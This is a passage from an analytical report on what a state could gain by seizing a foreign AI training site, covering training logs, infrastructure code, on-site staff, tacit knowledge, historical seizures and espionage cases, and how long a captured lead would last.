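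Public formulas disagree on the direction of some effects. Doubling the data lowers the best learning rate by 22% in the formula from Zhou and colleagues, but raises it in the one from Li and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues kept the batch size fixed and studied the constant phase of training, while Li and colleagues let the batch size vary and used a cosine schedule, which may explain the difference. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) finds similar contradictions over batch size and recommends choosing whatever batch size makes the best use of the hardware. An owner who did that would have a batch size suited to its own site, which might be a poor choice elsewhere.

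Instead of fitting a formula, some developers use maximal update parametrization, or μP, which rescales the initial weights and learning rates so that the best rate stays about the same as a model gets wider. They find the rate on a small model and use it on the large one. Romanyukov and colleagues cite an early case in which settings from a 40-million-parameter model worked on one with 6.7 billion, with about 7% extra computation. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) reports a small loss of quality when the learning rate came from a 58-million-parameter model and almost none when it came from a 136-million-parameter model. The best rate changed when training lasted longer at the same batch size.

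Zhou and colleagues compared the two approaches on a model with 4 billion parameters. After the decay phase, the version with the fitted rate scored 43.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the one with the transferred rate scored 42.2%. On a Chinese counterpart to MMLU, they scored 42.8% and 40.6%. These gaps are small but worth significant money at scale, and they come from choosing between two public methods.

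### What the logs add

The case for ignoring captured settings is that a state can download good ones. DeepSeek has published nearly every number needed to repeat its pretraining schedule. Li and colleagues used almost a million chip-hours, more than a third of what pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took, to develop their formula, then released it for free.

Frontier companies may have unpublished formulas fitted to much larger models. Their logs also record what went wrong, which a published schedule leaves out. A log can show that the loss jumped at a certain learning rate, that the team went back 4,000 steps, and that lowering the rate fixed the problem. If a state planned to test ten changes and the logs showed that seven had failed, it could skip those seven.

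Loss curves have a more immediate use. For training at a constant rate, Zhou and colleagues found that loss follows

L(D) = L₀ + A · D^(−γ)

where L₀, A and γ are constants to be fitted. Suppose that the log shows losses of 2.20 after 0.25 trillion tokens, 2.00 after 1 trillion and 1.90 after 4 trillion. Each fourfold increase in data halves the distance to 1.80, so the loss should be about 1.85 after 16 trillion. The state would have an estimate of how good the owner's model was going to be, before any gain from the decay. It could also use the curve to check its own training. If its copy of the run had a loss of 2.10 after 1 trillion tokens on the same data, its engineers would know that something was wrong, possibly weeks before they noticed it otherwise.

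A training site may hold only the logs of the run it was part of, since the small experiments used to choose the settings could have been run anywhere. An owner that collects logs at home, as most would for convenience, can delete the site's copies every day.

### Infrastructure code, part by part

Good infrastructure code reduces the time the chips spend waiting, but does not change how many operations a run needs. DeepSeek-V3 is a useful example because its developers described both the problems and the solutions.

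The first job is to divide the work among the machines. Most layers of DeepSeek-V3 contain 256 small networks called experts, and each token uses only 8 of them. The experts are on different machines, so tokens have to be sent to them and the results sent back. DeepSeek found that this communication took about as long as the computation itself, so training would take about twice as long if the chips waited for it every time. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, has the chips work on one part of the batch while data for another part is in transit, and DeepSeek reports that the transfers overlap completely with computation.

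DualPipe also shortens the idle time at the start and end of each step, when some stages of the pipeline have nothing to do. In an ordinary pipeline with P stages, the idle time is

(P − 1) · (F + B)

where F is the time for one portion of the batch to go forward through a stage and B the time for its gradients to come back. DeepSeek had 16 stages. With F = 1, B = 2 and 60 portions per step, the useful work takes 180 units and the idle time 45, or 20% of the total. For DualPipe the idle time is

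(P/2 − 1) · (X + B − 3W)

where X is the time for a forward and a backward portion handled together and W is the part of B spent on the gradients of the weights. With X = 3 and W = 1, that comes to 14 units, or 7% of the total. In exchange, each chip has to store two copies of its share of the parameters.

Kernels are the small programs that run directly on the chips. DeepSeek wrote its communication kernels for one particular network, in which links inside a server carried 160 gigabytes a second and links between servers carried 50. To avoid overloading the slower links, it sent each token to no more than four servers. DeepSeek also found that its chips kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up products of 8-bit numbers. This caused errors of nearly 2% in one test, which the engineers fixed by moving the partial sums to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products.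 A team that did not know about the flaw might have spent weeks looking for the cause of a disappointing run. A company that publishes less than DeepSeek probably has many such fixes in its code.

Data-loading code reads the next batch while the chips work on the current one. It may also contain processing choices that are not visible in the raw text. For example, DeepSeek rearranged about a tenth of its documents so that the model would learn to fill in a missing middle, and it randomly split some tokens that combined punctuation with a line break. A site that received finished batches from abroad would not have this code, although the results would be visible in the batches.

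The last part detects failures and restarts the run. If the program saves a checkpoint every τ minutes, each save stops training for s minutes, a restart takes r minutes and failures come every M minutes on average, the share of time spent on useful work is roughly

1 − s/τ − (τ/2 + r)/M

If a training run fails every three hours, takes one minute to save every half hour and needs ten minutes to restart, 83% of its time is spent on useful work. If better code saves to working memory every five minutes in six seconds and restarts in two minutes, that rises to 96%, which is like having 15% more chips.

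The largest runs depend on this code even more. The Gemini 2.5 run, for example, lost only 7% of its time despite frequent hardware failures. If four failures happened every hour and caused all of the lost time, each one wasted about a minute. If each restart had taken ten minutes, the run would have spent two-thirds of its time restarting.

### What higher utilisation is worth

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that a run achieves. DeepSeek's figures give 180,000 hours of chip time per trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, a trillion tokens take 2.2 × 10²³ operations, which works out to 343 trillion a second for each chip. The Nvidia H800 can do about 990 trillion a second with 16-bit numbers, so utilisation was about 35%. But DeepSeek did most of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high, and utilisation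 measured against that peak was only 17%, so comparisons between runs need to account for which peak was used.

If better code raises utilisation from 30% to 45%, it is worth

45% / 30% = 1.5

times the chips. A state with 10,000 chips could do the work of 15,000, and a 90-day run would take 60 days. This is a far larger gain than the state would get from the owner's learning rate. It also applies to every later run on those machines.

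How much seized infrastructure code helps depends on what the state would otherwise have used. Megatron and other public libraries already contain much of what a large run needs. If the state's engineers could reach 40% utilization with public software, raising it to 45% would help only as much as having 12.5% more chips. Infrastructure code saves the most for a state that has many chips but has never used them together to train one large model.

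### Whether the code works elsewhere

The more closely engineers fit code to one machine, the less of it works on another. DeepSeek sends each token to at most four servers, a limit that suits a network whose links within servers are about three times as fast as those between servers. With a different ratio, the limit might slow training down. Some of the kernels contain instructions in PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia chips, and a state with Chinese chips could not run them. The table gives rough expectations for each part.

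| Part of the code | On the seized machines | On other Nvidia machines | On another maker's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division of work | Works for the original number of machines | Needs new settings | The method carries over, most of the code does not |
| Kernels | Work | Work on similar chips, may need rewriting for newer ones | Need rewriting |
| Data loading | Works | Works | Mostly works |
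| Failure detection and restart | Works if the state controls the management software | Needs adapting | Needs more adapting |

The strongest reason to value the code more highly in a seizure than in a theft is that the host state also has the hardware it ran on, while a spy who copied the files would have to find suitable hardware. The code would still not fit the seized hardware perfectly, because the site was one part of a larger run. If the owner had split the model's layers between countries, the program would wait for activations from a site that was no longer connected, and the state would have to divide the work differently before it could train anything.

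The match also gets worse with time. If 1% of the chips fail permanently each month and the state cannot buy replacements, 89% still work after a year. Newer chips may make some of the code unnecessary. DeepSeek noted that Nvidia's next generation of chips would support in hardware the kind of fine-grained scaling that DeepSeek's kernels had to do in software.

### Source code and compiled programs

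With source code, the state's engineers could change the number of machines, the size of the model or the training method. Compiled programs are much less flexible, because the compiler often fixes the batch sizes, layer sizes and number of chips in advance. With only compiled programs, the engineers could repeat the owner's run but might be unable to train a larger model or leave out a failed rack without first reconstructing the program.

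How much source code a site holds depends partly on the software. Many developers use PyTorch and program it in Python, which usually runs directly from source, so their sites would hold readable code unless the owner had hidden it. Google's centrally directed runs need less source code on site. In either case, the kernels often arrive compiled, and they are the hardest part to reconstruct and the least useful on other chips.

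### What earlier leaks gave the recipients

The best-documented theft of infrastructure secrets was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. The files covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a custom networking card. The original indictment mentioned more than 500 files and a later one more than 1,000. Prosecutors showed the jury evidence that he had copied more than 2,000 pages.

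While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up, Rongshu, and founded another, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document about Google's platform of ten thousand chips: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding wrote in an application to a Shanghai talent programme that he would help China build computing infrastructure equal to the international standard, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026).

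A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. An FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported in August that the judge had thrown out the espionage convictions, leaving only those for trade-secret theft, because there was too little evidence that Ding had known or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* adds that Ding must pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine.

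Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

The accounts of the case describe a business plan, meetings with investors and a job offer, but no working supercomputer and no trained model. The standard sentencing range was zero to six months. American guidelines generally recommend longer sentences for larger financial losses, so the range suggests that the court had no large proven loss to consider. In a statement after the verdict, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, Google thanked the jury and did not estimate the files' value.

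This is weak evidence that the files were worthless. Prosecutors charged Ding about three months after he left Google, and a start-up without thousands of chips could not have used most of what he took. Much of it concerned chips that Google designs for itself. A state that seized a Google site would have those chips and could use the documents to operate and repair them.

The 2026 leak of the source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is less relevant. Claude Code is an application that sends requests to a model. Its source could help a competitor build a similar product, but it does not contain the software that trains the model.

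DeepSeek released some of its infrastructure code in 2025, including DualPipe. Anyone with similar Nvidia machines can now use it, so a state would save nothing by seizing the same code. The release shows that a company can publish working infrastructure code and remain competitive. It is hard to tell from outside whether that is because the code is worth little without the people who wrote it, or because DeepSeek had already moved on to something better.

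### Timing an outside team

The value of the code would be much clearer if someone measured how long a new team needs to get a large run going with and without it. A company or government could lend clusters to four similarly experienced teams, none of whom had worked for the owner, and have them train the same model on the same data. One team would receive the source code, another only the compiled programs, and a third only public software. A fourth would receive the source code but use a different maker's chips. The clusters would otherwise be identical, and all the teams should have the same AI programming tools, which might be able to write much of the missing code.

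The organisers would record how many days passed before each team's run had gone a full week without engineers having to intervene, and what utilisation it then reached. If preparation takes p days and the run would take R days at the owner's utilisation u₁, a team that reaches utilisation u finishes after

p + R · u₁/u

days. Suppose that the owner's run takes 90 days at 45%. A team that needs 14 days with the source code and matches the owner's utilisation finishes after 104 days. If the team with public software needs 70 days and reaches 30%, it finishes after 205. The code would have saved 101 days, 45 of them through faster training and the other 56 through a quicker start.

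A test on a few hundred chips would be cheaper but miss many of the problems, because failures that are rare on a small cluster happen every hour on a large one. A company opening a new site could collect some of the same data cheaply by recording how long its newly hired engineers take to reach a stable run without help from the old team.

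## What the engineers on site know

Few people who work at a large data centre help design the models trained there. Most of the staff keep the power, cooling, network and machines working, while the engineers in charge of training can usually work from the owner's offices in another country. A host state that seized the site would therefore find people who could help it run the machines, but few who could explain the training recipe, unless the owner had stationed training engineers there.

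### Who works at the site

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that about 1,500 people were building OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, but that only about 100 would work there full-time once it was finished. Employers at such sites typically advertise for people who can install servers, lay fibre and replace failed parts, and they seldom ask for machine learning experience. The table shows a typical division of the work.

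| Role | Usual workplace | What the person would know |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical and cooling technicians | On site | How much power the machines can draw, and what to do when the cooling fails |
| Hardware technicians | On site | Which parts fail most, how to test them and where the spares are |
| Network engineers | On site or elsewhere | How the machines are connected and how to find a slow link |
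| Reliability engineers, who keep large software systems running | Mostly elsewhere, but on site while it is opening | How to restart a run and isolate a faulty machine, and some of the settings |
| Training engineers and researchers | Elsewhere | Why the team chose its settings, what it tried and dropped, and what it plans next |

Published accounts of large runs give some idea of how often such runs need technicians and expert engineers. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of training on up to 16,384 chips. The run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about eight times a day, mostly because of hardware faults. Software handled nearly all of these stops, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. At that rate, a state that took over the site with its management software intact would need technicians every day but an expert only once every 18 days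 on average.

Meta's earlier model OPT-175B needed far more attention than Llama 3. The researchers restarted training by hand at least 35 times in two months, on only 992 chips. Their published logbook shows that when the loss rose sharply, they lowered the learning rate and went back to an earlier checkpoint. They also asked the cloud company to replace faulty machines. Its technicians would have known which machines had failed, but they had no need to know why the researchers had changed the learning rate. By the time of Llama 3, Meta had evidently automated much of its engineers' manual work with software, which a host state could capture.

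The people on site will know more if the site is still opening, because reliability engineers often travel there to get the first runs working. They may also know more if each site runs its own training loop, as in Decoupled DiLoCo, since someone may have to fix it locally. In a joint project like the one Forethought proposes, the host state's best source might be its own citizens who have returned from working at the project's headquarters.

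The owner's home government can also have people withdrawn. In October 2022 the United States barred American citizens and residents from supporting the production of certain advanced chips in China without a licence. Within days, American equipment makers withdrew engineers from the Chinese memory-chip company YMTC. An owner that expected a seizure could withdraw its engineers too, although it would have to leave enough technicians to keep the training run going.

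### What written instructions leave out

Tacit knowledge is skill that people have but have not written down, and that others learn by working with them. *The TEA Set*, a 1974 study by the sociologist Harry Collins, gives the best-known example. It describes British laboratories trying to build a new kind of gas laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had developed and described in publications. None of them got one working from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one, and contact with someone who merely knew about the laser was not enough. For example, the leads to certain components had to be short, but the circuit diagrams did not give their length, and some people who had built working lasers did not at first realise that it mattered.

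Collins later described a case that took much longer. Physicists in Moscow had measured how long sapphire crystals keep vibrating, and for about 20 years no Western group could match their results. A Glasgow group matched them in 1999, after members of the two teams had spent time in each other's laboratories.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi extended the argument to a whole technology in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). American weapons designers told them in interviews that computer models left out part of what happens in a real explosion, and that it took years of working beside experienced colleagues to learn when to trust the models. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if a whole generation of designers retired without training successors, later engineers would have to reinvent part of what had been lost. They also pointed out that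 the United States took about three years to build the first bomb, while the Soviet Union took four despite having detailed descriptions from the spy Klaus Fuchs. Britain took about five, although British scientists had worked on the American project.

The time the Soviet Union and Britain took to build a bomb is weak evidence for tacit knowledge, because they spent much of it producing the nuclear material. In the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory in the United States asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and its experts judged the design credible. This is evidence against the need for tacit knowledge, but only at the design stage, because nobody built the bomb.

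In AI training, tacit knowledge would include knowing when a rising loss will correct itself, when to stop the run, and which results from small models will hold for large ones. Configuration files contain the outcome of these judgements but not the reasons for them. In RAND's study of algorithmic insights, experts rated spying through people as the greatest threat, which fits the view that much useful knowledge is in people's heads.

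### Why software may be easier to take over

The objection is that a laser builder has to make a new object from a description, whereas a host state has an exact copy of the program. If its engineers run the program on the same machines and data for 100 steps, they can compare the loss at every step with the owner's log. If the losses differ, they know within minutes that something is wrong. Collins's laser builders spent weeks or months on each attempt, and they could not tell from a failure which difference had caused it.

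Researchers have sometimes reproduced new methods quickly without help from the inventors. In January 2025, within days of DeepSeek's paper on training reasoning models, a group at Berkeley reproduced its central effect in a small model for about $30. The group used a simple number game, so the result is weak evidence of how hard the method is to run on thousands of chips.

A larger test suggests that contact still helps. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Edward Raff tried to implement the methods of 255 papers from their text, without using the authors' code, and succeeded with 63.5%. He wrote to some authors with questions, and reproduced about 85% of the papers whose authors replied and about 4% of those whose authors did not. Authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers, so contact probably explains only part of the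 difference. A state with the owner's working code would start from a much better position than Raff did.

Anthropic appears to think that a written account of its methods would help other companies. In 2026 it let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, study how quickly its research was speeding up, and then removed much of the evidence from the public report. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said this was because the details were commercially sensitive and publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Competitors reading the report could not have questioned Anthropic's staff, so he must think the details keep much of their value without staff to explain them.

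The objection is strongest when the state only wants to repeat the owner's run. If it has fewer machines, different chips or only a third of the model's layers, its engineers have to change the program, and they can no longer use the old log to predict the loss. They would need to know why the owner made each choice, and the people who knew would probably be abroad.

### What states gained from captured machines and engineers

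The Soviet copy of the American B-29 bomber shows what a state can do when it has a machine but none of its designers. Three B-29s landed intact in the Soviet Far East in 1944 after raids on Japanese targets, and the Soviet government kept them. In June 1945 it ordered the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev to copy them. His team took one apart, kept one for reference and flew the third. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, about 23 months after the order. Boeing's prototype had first flown 25 months after it was ordered.

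Having a finished B-29 to copy hardly shortened this stage, mainly because Soviet factories first had to learn to make many of the materials and parts. But it spared Tupolev the risk of choosing a design that would not work. The factories built nearly 850 Tu-4s, but jet fighters were soon shooting down B-29s over Korea, so the copy was ageing almost as soon as it entered service.

On 22 October 1946 the Soviet Union also took between 2,200 and 2,500 German specialists from its occupation zone to the Soviet Union, along with about 4,000 relatives. Most of the specialists worked on aircraft and fewer than 200 on rockets. By then, Soviet engineers had spent more than a year in Germany rebuilding the V-2 rocket and its drawings with German help. In late 1947 the first V-2s launched in the Soviet Union went off course, and German specialists helped find the fault. A Soviet copy of the V-2, the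 R-1, flew in 1948.

After that the Soviet authorities kept the rocket specialists on an island in Lake Seliger, away from the main programme. The Germans designed several new missiles, but the Soviet Union built none of them. Most of the specialists went home in the early 1950s. Historians still disagree about how much the German designs influenced Soviet ones.

German engine specialists contributed more. A team at Kuybyshev that included former Junkers and BMW engineers worked for years on a large turboprop, which Soviet engineers developed into the NK-12. This engine powers the Tu-95 bomber, whose fuselage descends from the Tu-4. The Tu-95 thus drew on what Soviet engineers had learned from both a captured aircraft and captured specialists.

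The United States brought over more than 1,600 German scientists, engineers and technicians under Operation Paperclip. It had also shipped home parts for about 100 V-2s and several tons of documents. About 120 members of Wernher von Braun's rocket team went to Texas, where they helped the army launch V-2s and taught American engineers. They had little money for new designs until the Korean War. Their Redstone missile first flew in 1953, and a rocket based on it launched the first American satellite in 1958. The team later led the development of the Saturn V, which took astronauts to the Moon.

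The rocket engineers in both countries had built the same weapon, but only the Americans put theirs in charge of new projects. Even so, the American team took eight years to produce a new missile. A state that wanted a quick gain from captured engineers would get it mainly by having them help with the machines it had also seized.

### What East German spies contributed

These cases do not show what would have happened without the captured people or machines. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, estimated this for East Germany, whose informants in the West sent home large amounts of technical information. They measured its effect on total factor productivity, the output an industry gets from given amounts of capital and labour:

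A = Y / (K^α · L^(1−α))

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and α is the weight given to capital. If two industries have the same machines and workers, the one with better methods has the higher A.

Glitz and Meyersson used records of what the informants supplied between 1970 and 1989. They compared the flow of information to each industry with changes in that industry's productivity gap with West Germany. The gap narrowed more in industries that received more information. ITIF (2022), an American think tank, reports that increasing the flow by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, reduced the gap by 7.3 percentage points. Using output per worker instead of A gave similar results, according to BSE Focus' *The benefits of industrial espionage*.

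Glitz and Meyersson's published paper estimates that, without espionage, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. This means espionage raised it by about 15% (1/0.867 ≈ 1.15). In a 2017 draft, they estimated that espionage narrowed the gap by 6.3 percentage points. The two figures nearly agree if East German productivity was about 47% of West Germany's, because 13.3% of 47% is about 6.3 percentage points.

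Most of the benefit came from relatively few high-quality pieces of information. This supports Amodei's claim that a few lines of code can be very valuable, and suggests that a state needs people who can recognise those lines among millions. The gains were also larger in industries already close to the West German level, presumably because their engineers were better able to use what they received.

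As in any study of this kind, the spies may have concentrated on industries that were about to improve anyway. Even with its spies, East Germany remained far behind. The table shows how closely each historical case resembles the seizure of a training site.

| Case | Where the comparison holds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| B-29 | The state had the machine but not its designers, and had to fit it to its own industry | Soviet factories had to remake every part, while software copies exactly. The state could not copy the chips at all |
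| German specialists in the Soviet Union | The state held people and equipment together | It moved whole teams, including senior designers, who would probably not be at a training site |
| German specialists in the United States | They were useful for many years after their original work was out of date | They had lost their employer and their industry, while AI engineers can usually find well-paid work elsewhere |
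| East German espionage | A less advanced economy received technical information and had to make use of it | The information arrived over two decades and covered many industries, and a seizure happens once |

### Whether the engineers would stay and help

History suggests that detained specialists will often do the work they are given, but that a wary government may give them little to do. Soviet officials did not trust the German rocket engineers with their most secret projects, so the engineers' knowledge became more outdated and less valuable each year. The engine team at Kuybyshev, however, had a clear task and was able to finish it. Von Braun's engineers had contracts, could bring their families and later became American citizens, and many stayed for the rest of their careers.

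A specialist may also return with knowledge the original owner never had. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian whom the Soviet Union had taken prisoner, worked there on gas centrifuges and left in 1956 without his notes. He then rebuilt the centrifuge from memory at the University of Virginia. A host state that held foreign engineers and later released them could lose some of its own secrets in the same way.

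Foreign engineers at a seized site would have strong reasons not to help the state. Their employer could sue them, and their home government could prosecute them, as the United States prosecuted Linwei Ding for copying Google's files. Local technicians might be more willing, and might have few other places to work, but they would know less about training models.

China has recently gone further than other countries in keeping AI specialists from leaving. In March 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. That year, Chinese authorities also advised leading AI researchers and company founders not to visit the United States, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. By 2026, some specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before any foreign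 trip. Officials chose them for their importance to the country, so junior staff could be included. The Straits Times relied on anonymous sources, who did not know how many people the approval requirement would affect.

The Chinese authorities also barred two founders of the AI company Manus from leaving the country during an investigation into its $2 billion sale to Meta. Manus had moved from China to Singapore before the sale. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reported that on 15 September 2026 China introduced wider rules allowing exit bans on people deemed to endanger its industrial or technological security. Two weeks later, InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed permission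 to travel too.

These restrictions keep people in the country but do not make them more productive. The Straits Times notes that they could make recruiting harder for Chinese companies and push ambitious engineers to leave early in their careers, before anyone thinks them important enough to stop. The restrictions apply to China's own citizens, whereas a host state that stopped foreign engineers from leaving would also have to deal with their governments. If a site's owner thought the state was likely to do this, it would have another reason to keep its training engineers at home.

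### What companies pay for such people

AI companies have paid very large sums for individual researchers. In 2025 The New York Times reported that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years, or $62.5 million a year, which is roughly a thousand times what a data-centre technician earns. If he worked on training runs that cost a billion dollars a year, a compute multiplier of 1.07 would save enough to cover his pay.

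Companies also pay to hire teams. In July 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion to hire the chief executive and some of the researchers of the coding start-up Windsurf and to license its technology. Google did not buy the company, and the licence was not exclusive, so Windsurf could still use the technology. In 2024 Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in a similar deal with Character.AI, which brought Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the design behind most modern language models, back to Google.

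Such prices suggest that companies do not expect to get everything they need from code and documents. But a buyer is also paying for the researchers' future ideas, for their ability to attract colleagues, and for keeping them away from competitors. In the team deals, much of the money goes to investors. The prices therefore do not measure what a state would gain from holding the same people against their will. The researchers who command these prices are also the least likely to be working at a foreign data centre, because the owner gains nothing from having them on site.

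### Whether AI agents can replace missing engineers

A state without the owner's engineers could ask AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, to study the captured code and get it running. AI companies already rely on such agents for much of their own research. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, where collaborating means doing large parts under close direction. It did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

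Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, which measure shares of the work rather than shares of its value. People still do work such as deciding what to try and checking whether the result makes sense, and a host state would lack that expertise. METR's study, published in November 2026, found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's finding that AI helped mainly by assisting people and seldom contributed on its own.

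Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This estimate comes from informal polls and interviews, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. Both figures can be right if researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments. By the earlier formula for research speed, if waiting takes up 45% of the time, making the rest of the work 12 times as fast only doubles the overall pace. A host state would probably gain less from AI. The models that sped up Anthropic's work are unreleased, and American companies could cut off the state's access to the others, so it might have to use models that anyone can download. With fewer chips, it would also spend longer waiting. If waiting took up 70% of the time and AI made the rest of the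 work three times as fast, its research would speed up by only 25%.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two research questions from unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, further credit for experiments on rented chips, and open web access. The original researchers then graded each agent's paper as they would a submission to a leading conference. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8.

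The agents did all the engineering. They set up the machines, ran hundreds of experiments and recovered from nearly every fault, including four rented machines that kept crashing because of a missing system folder. Human help was limited to a bug in the software that controlled the agents, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed 11 specialists beforehand, and nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

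The research was poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the papers scored 2 and 1. The agents had thought of hypotheses similar to those of the human researchers, but dropped them after small, unreliable tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When automated reviewers pointed out serious weaknesses, the agents added caveats to their claims but kept the same approach. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different control software produced nearly all of the same failures.

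The evidence is limited to five runs, including two pilots, on two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Newer models might do better. The experiments used a few chips at a time, so they do not show whether agents could manage a run on thousands.

The results suggest that a host state could replace the owner's engineers with agents more easily for restarting a run than for improving it. A restart has clear goals, because the state can compare the loss with the captured log and measure how busy the chips are. Kirgis and colleagues note that agents have already beaten human experts at tasks with a fixed score of this kind, such as making small language models train faster. Deciding what to do with a model that has lost a third of its layers is closer to the open-ended research that the agents failed at.

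An owner's use of agents may also leave less knowledge only in its engineers' heads. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any given time in August 2026. Each agent needs written instructions, and Anthropic's monitoring systems track what the agents do. These records would explain many choices that the code doesn't. An owner can store them at home, but agents that repair a run at a remote site might leave some there.

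### Measuring what one engineer adds

A direct test would compare teams that had the same code and documents, with and without someone who had worked on the original run. Like the timing trial for infrastructure code, it could measure the number of days until the run is stable. Some teams would work alone, some would have one of the owner's training engineers, some would have a technician from the site, and some would have AI agents but nobody from the owner. Comparing the training engineer with the technician matters most for a seizure, because a state is much more likely to find the technician.

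Much of the engineer's value would come from solving problems that the documents do not cover. If a team meets q such problems in turn, spends a days on each without help and b days with it, the engineer saves

q · (a − b)

days. With 20 problems that take four days alone and half a day with help, the saving is 70 days. The organisers should record every question and its answer. If the team could have found most of the answers in the logs, better documents or an AI system that searched them might do nearly as well.

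Teams differ in ability, so one of each kind would prove little. If the time they take typically varies by s days and each group has n teams, the standard error of the difference between two groups is

s · √(2/n)

With s = 20 and n = 8, this is 10 days. Chance alone would then be unlikely to produce a difference of 20 days, but it might produce one of 10. Running eight teams per group on a large cluster would be expensive, so the organisers could use a few hundred chips and introduce faults that occur on larger clusters.

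Each team should both repeat the original run and adapt it to fewer machines and a model with some of its layers missing. If the training engineer saved little time on the repeat but a lot on the adaptation, engineers would matter most to a state that had seized one site of a divided run. Half of the engineers should answer questions only in writing, and the other half should sit with their teams. Collins's account of the laser builders predicts that teams with an engineer beside them would finish sooner, but written answers should work about as well if software is different.

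## How long the captured knowledge stays ahead of what is public

Whoever the state finds to run a captured recipe, its advantage lasts only until public methods catch up. Suppose that the recipe has a compute multiplier of G over the best public methods on the day of the seizure, and that public methods improve by a factor of r each year. After t years, public methods have a multiplier of rᵗ, which equals G when

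t = ln G / ln r

A tenfold advantage therefore lasts about 2.1 years if r is 3, 1.3 years if r is 6 and 0.8 years if r is 16. A twofold advantage lasts between three and eight months over the same range. The advantage left after t years is G/rᵗ. If r is 6 and the state needs six months to get the recipe working, a tenfold advantage shrinks to 4.1-fold before the first run begins.

### What the formula assumes

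The formula assumes that public methods improve steadily and that G is the same on the state's machines as on the owner's. It also assumes that all public progress repeats what the state captured. If other developers find different improvements, the state can add these to its own and stay ahead for longer. Let q be the share of public progress, measured in logarithms, that repeats captured methods. The advantage then lasts

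ln G / (q · ln r)

years. With G = 10, r = 6 and q = 0.5, this is 2.6 years instead of 1.3. In practice, improvements often overlap. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested a series of changes on small language models. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together gave only 7.9.

G also has to be measured, because if it is calculated from a guess about how far ahead the owner is, the formula just returns that guess. Aschenbrenner's tenfold figure corresponds to a two-year lead at his rate of progress, so the formula would return two years. If all anyone knows is that the owner is four months ahead, G is 1.4 at r = 3 and 2.5 at r = 16, and the lead lasts four months in either case.

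### Estimates of the rate

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). *Algorithmic progress in language models* analysed more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two text-prediction tests. It estimated that the computation needed for a given result halved about every eight months, which is a fall by a factor of 2.8 a year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, or factors of 5.3 to 1.8 a year.

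Text-prediction tests miss much of what recent models can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability and fitted

C = k · ln F + b

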